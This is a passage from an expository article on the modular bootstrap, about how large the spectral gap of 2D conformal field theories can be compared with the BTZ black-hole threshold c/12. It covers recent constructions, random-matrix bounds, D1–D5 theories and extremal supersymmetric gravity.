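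### The distance that remains

A slope of 1/12 would mean that every large universe contains something about as light as the lightest BTZ black hole. With a slope of 1/8.503, the lightest object could be up to 1.41 times as heavy as that black hole, and with the numerical estimate of 1/9.08, up to 1.32 times.

Chang, Liu and Ma (2026), in *Large gaps and BTZ entropy in modular spectra with positive integer degeneracies*, constructed lists of primaries with a gap of

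Δ₁ = (1 + κ)(c − 1)/12

for every sufficiently large c, where κ can be any small enough positive number. The spins in these lists are whole numbers, the counts are positive whole numbers, and the partition function is the same for every description of the torus, twisted or not. Ignoring the spins turns each list into a solution of the spinless equation, so the exact spinless slope must be at least (1 + κ)/12. The proof doesn't say how large κ can be. If the numerical estimate is right, it can't exceed about 0.32.

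The same lists limit every stronger method that uses only the torus. Adding spin and whole-number counts may lower the slope but can't lower it to 1/12.

A theory with a gap in this range would lack an enormous number of expected black-hole states. At c = 1200, the estimated limiting slope corresponds to Δ = 132, where a BTZ black hole has an entropy of about 711, or roughly 10³⁰⁹ states.

This many states can be missing with little effect because black holes between Δ = c/12 and Δ = c/6 do not dominate at any temperature. At the temperature where such a black hole would be in equilibrium, empty AdS₃ with a little radiation has a lower free energy, so the vacuum contributes most of the partition function. As Chang and colleagues note, the leading free energy of a theory with few light states determines the entropy above Δ = c/6 but not in this intermediate range.

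### The case for c/12 and an objection to it

The usual argument for c/12 comes from gravity. BTZ black holes need no matter, so every theory of gravity in AdS₃ should have them, starting at zero energy on the ring. Under the AdS/CFT correspondence they correspond to primaries, so the CFT should have primaries at all Δ from about c/12 up, and a much larger gap should be impossible.

Perlmutter objects that this argument applies only to CFTs that gravity describes, whereas a bootstrap bound must hold for every unitary CFT. Recent research suggests that smooth AdS₃ geometries describe certain averages over CFT data, not the exact data of one CFT. An unusually structured CFT could differ from the average, and the gravity argument would then not imply that it has primaries near c/12.

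Some CFTs from string theory have a large central charge but no ordinary gravity description. Perlmutter (2026), in *Gravity as Large Scale Structure*, discusses the D1–D5 theories, which depend on the numbers N₁ and N₅ of two kinds of brane, the extended objects on which strings can end. In the simplest version, the central charge is c = 6N₁N₅.

Supergravity, which is Einstein's gravity with supersymmetric matter, is a good approximation only if N₁ and N₅ are both large. The square of the universe's radius, measured in string lengths, is N₅ times the string coupling. If N₅ = 1, the universe can be much larger than a string only if strings interact strongly, and then the approximation fails. A duality exchanges N₁ and N₅, so it also fails if N₁ = 1. The product of N₁ and N₅ is c/6. At c = 59,994, this product is 9,999, or 99 × 101, so both numbers can be fairly large. At c = 60,042, it is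 10,007, which is prime, so one of them has to be 1. There are infinitely many primes, so this problem recurs however large c becomes.

These theories support the objection's premise that a large c does not guarantee a gravity description. However, they do not have large gaps, because their supersymmetry comes with conserved currents that are Virasoro primaries with Δ = 1. Their gap is therefore at most 1 at any c.

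### Does the comparison with clock-hand fields support the objection?

Perlmutter also compares the problem with theories of c clock-hand fields, about which more is known. The typical gap in those theories is about c/(2πe), and a gravity-like calculation gives the same value. The best upper bound, now c/π², is 1.73 times as large. If theories with only Virasoro symmetry behave similarly, gravity may predict a gap of c/12 for an ordinary theory, while a few special theories may have larger gaps.

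At small c, special structure raises the gap well above the typical value. At c = 4, the sphere-volume formula, which reduces to c/(2πe) at large c, gives a typical gap of about 0.35, but the theory equivalent to eight free fermions has a gap of 1.

Nobody knows whether this advantage survives at large c, where the densest sphere packings proved to exist correspond only to the typical gap.

The comparison is also limited because physicists can't define a typical theory with only Virasoro symmetry. They can define a typical clock-hand theory because those theories form a continuous space with a natural measure of volume, but they have no complete list of theories with only Virasoro symmetry and no comparable measure on them. The clock-hand theories therefore give a good reason not to treat the gravity argument as a proof of a universal bound, but they provide little evidence that any CFT at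 large c has a gap above c/12.

### Adding spin

With spin included, we can ask directly what partition function gravity predicts. The gravitational calculation adds up contributions from the solid spaces that have a given torus as their boundary. The solid space is empty AdS₃ if the ring of space shrinks to a point inside it, and a BTZ black hole if the loop of time does. There are infinitely many others, in which a loop that winds around both directions shrinks to a point.

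Alexander Maloney and Edward Witten calculated this sum, and Christoph Keller and Maloney later developed it further. The continuous solution V(t) + V(1/t) is a simplified version that keeps only empty space and the basic black hole. The full sum is invariant under every change of description, including those with twists, but Chang and colleagues list several defects in it:

- The spectrum above the vacuum is continuous.
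- The count of spinless primaries exactly at the threshold is negative.
- At large odd spin, the density of states is negative in extremely narrow ranges just above the lowest allowed energy.

No unitary theory on a ring has such a spectrum, so this sum cannot be the complete partition function of pure gravity.

One proposed repair adds particles that turn the space around them into a cone whose total angle is a full circle divided by a whole number. This can remove the negative densities, but the lightest of these particles has Δ = c/16, below the black-hole threshold, so the theory is no longer pure gravity. Another repair includes geometries that don't solve Einstein's equations and slightly shifts the lower edge of the black-hole spectrum. A third, based on string theory, has no negative densities and a gap of (c − 1)/12, but its spectrum is still continuous.

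Claude's result gives an upper limit for the spinning bootstrap, since adding conditions can't weaken a bound. It doesn't determine how much spin improves the slope, and the exact spinning slope at large c is unknown.

Known CFTs reach the spinning bound of c/6 + 1/3 at small c. The theory at c = 2 has a gap of 2/3, and another at c = 4 has a gap of 1.

### Requiring whole-number counts

At c = 1.003, Benjamin and colleagues lowered the rigorous bound from 0.5005 to 0.041 by requiring a whole number of pairs of spin-1 primaries in a chosen window. They used derivatives up to order 59, and the bound was still falling roughly in inverse proportion to the order. It can't fall below (c − 1)/12, which is 0.00025 here, so it must eventually flatten out. They suggest that the gap may shrink to zero as c approaches 1 from above.

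No known CFT tests this suggestion, since the smallest known central charge above 1 is 8/7, or about 1.14. Above c = 1.2, the whole-number condition lowers the bound by only a few hundredths. Claude's limit doesn't help near c = 1 either. It is a spinless bound, so it can't be stronger than the best bound with spin, and at c = 1.003 it must be at least about 0.50, twelve times the whole-number bound.

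Combining whole-number counts with other assumptions can bring a bound very close to a real theory. Chu and Jung report that Fitzpatrick and Li assumed left–right symmetry and a gap among the spin-1 primaries, and obtained Δ₁ ≤ 0.750746 at c = 3. The expected value is 3/4, the largest gap for three clock-hand fields. The formula c/6 + 1/3 gives 0.833.

Crossing symmetry provides further information. It requires that different ways of pairing four operators give the same correlation. *The Virasoro Bootstrap* (2026) finds that crossing excludes a larger region near c = 1 than an earlier search for whole-number spectra, which found none with gaps between 0.3 and 0.5 for c between 1 and 1.06. But the crossing argument depends on the assumption that the lightest primary has no spin and does not appear when two copies of it combine.

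These results reveal little about black holes, because a universe with c = 1.003 has a radius of only about 0.67G. At large c, the construction by Chang and colleagues shows directly that whole-number counts are compatible with a gap above the threshold.

The construction starts from the sum over geometries and works upwards in energy. In each energy band, it replaces the continuous spread of primaries with a finite number of discrete states. This breaks modular symmetry, so the construction adds a correction that restores the symmetry exactly and changes the spectrum at higher energies but not the levels already built.

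These corrections stay small because the new states match many moments of the old spread, meaning its total count, average energy, average squared energy and so on. For example, two single states at −0.577 and 0.577 have the same total count, and the same averages up to the cube, as two states' worth of density spread evenly from −1 to 1. Matching more moments requires more states, and at large c there are enough to match a great many. Chang and colleagues prove that the sum of all the corrections converges at every positive temperature. They have also used Lean to formalise the theorem about the gaps.

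The spectra with the largest gaps don't look like ordinary gravity. Well below the gap there are only boundary gravitons, even at energies where BTZ black holes should exist. Just above it, there are exponentially more states than the BTZ entropy predicts, as if the missing states had been moved there. At high enough energies the number of states matches the BTZ prediction, but how the excess disappears in between is an open problem.

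The construction also does not give a CFT, because it doesn't specify how the states interact. Some or all of its spectra may fail other tests.

### Assuming chaotic energy levels

Perlmutter gets a limiting slope of 1/12 by adding an assumption about the pattern of high energy levels. In many chaotic quantum systems, the levels resemble the eigenvalues of a large random matrix, which repel one another and so are spaced fairly evenly. If levels were scattered independently, the number in a range expected to hold a million would typically be off by about a thousand. For random-matrix levels, it would be off by only one or two. Black holes show many signs of this behaviour, so it is a natural assumption for a theory of gravity.

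The proof compares two hypothetical CFTs with the same c and no primaries at or below the threshold, except the vacuum. Subtracting one partition function from the other cancels the vacuum and leaves only heavy states, which count positively if they belong to the first theory and negatively if they belong to the second. From the spinless primaries, Perlmutter builds the function

L(s) = ζ(2s) Σ a(λ) / λ^(s − 1/2)

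Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, λ is the height Δ − (c − 1)/12 above the threshold, and a(λ) is the difference between the two counts. Multiplying L by a known factor turns modular invariance into a symmetry between s and 1 − s.

Functions of this kind, called L-functions, can also be written as products over the points where they are zero. Equating the sum over energy levels with the product over zeros gives equations that relate the lightest level to all the others. The random-matrix assumption controls the contribution of the high levels, while complex analysis controls the zeros without any assumption about where they lie. The conclusion is

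Δ₁ − (c − 1)/12 ≤ o(c)

The symbol o(c) stands for a quantity whose ratio to c approaches zero as c grows. The excess over the threshold may therefore still increase, but only more slowly than c.

The theorem allows one exceptional value of the spinless gap at each large c because the proof compares theories in pairs. It shows that two different values can't both lie far above the threshold, but it doesn't rule out a single large value. If one theory has a gap that grows in proportion to c, the bound on all the others becomes much tighter: their gaps can exceed the threshold by at most a constant times log² c. At c = 1,000,000, log² c is about 191, while the threshold is about 83,333.

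Claude's limit also applies to the exceptional case, because the spinless bootstrap requires no assumption about chaos. Even an exceptional theory must have a primary below the spinless bound. For all the other theories in Perlmutter's class, the random-matrix bound is stronger at large c, so knowing the exact spinless slope does not improve the bound.

The construction by Chang and colleagues gives many different gaps above c/12 at the same large c. This result and Perlmutter's theorem can both be correct only if the large-gap spectra violate the random-matrix assumption, apart from any that share a single exceptional value of the spinless gap. The pile-up of states just above the gap may be one sign of such a violation. A violation would fit Perlmutter's view that theories with very large gaps, if they exist, have special structure and are not typical theories of gravity.

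### Pure gravity

One known CFT has a gap of exactly c/12. It combines a left-moving and a right-moving copy of the monster theory, so c = 24 in each direction and the lightest primaries have Δ = 2. It has the smallest c of the theories Witten proposed, and those with larger c, if they exist, have gaps below c/12. No known CFT at large c has a gap close to c/12, let alone the spinless limit.

In *Topological Modular Forms Constrain Threshold States in Extremal N=1 AdS3 Gravity*, Yoshida (2026) uses topology to derive a further restriction on supersymmetric versions of Witten's proposal. One half of such a theory has central charge 12n, and its strictest version has no primaries exactly at the black-hole threshold. At n = 3, this strict version has 95 ground states in the sector where fermions are periodic around the ring. The Witten index is the number of bosonic ground states minus the number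 of fermionic ones, and it must be odd because the two numbers add up to 95.

A conjectured relation with topological modular forms, a structure from algebraic topology, requires the index at n = 3 to be a multiple of 8, and the strict version fails this requirement. Each primary added at the threshold lowers the number of ground states by one, so an odd number of threshold primaries would make the index even. Yoshida proves that the same problem arises for infinitely many odd values of n if the conjectured rule holds. The argument doesn't show that a theory with the extra primaries exists. Claude's result doesn't affect this argument, because the ordinary torus partition functions don't determine the index.

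Pure gravity without separate halves or supersymmetry passes the torus test at every sufficiently large c. A second family of spectra from Chang and colleagues has its first primary at (c − 1)/12 + δ, where δ is any fixed non-negative number. In suitably chosen members of this family, the density of states, slightly smoothed in energy, agrees with the BTZ prediction at every order in 1/c, including at energies where black holes never dominate.

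Many spectra pass this torus test at the same c, so the test does not narrow them to a single candidate for pure gravity. Chang and colleagues propose looking next for interaction strengths that satisfy crossing symmetry, then testing the candidates on a torus with one operator inserted and on a surface with two holes.
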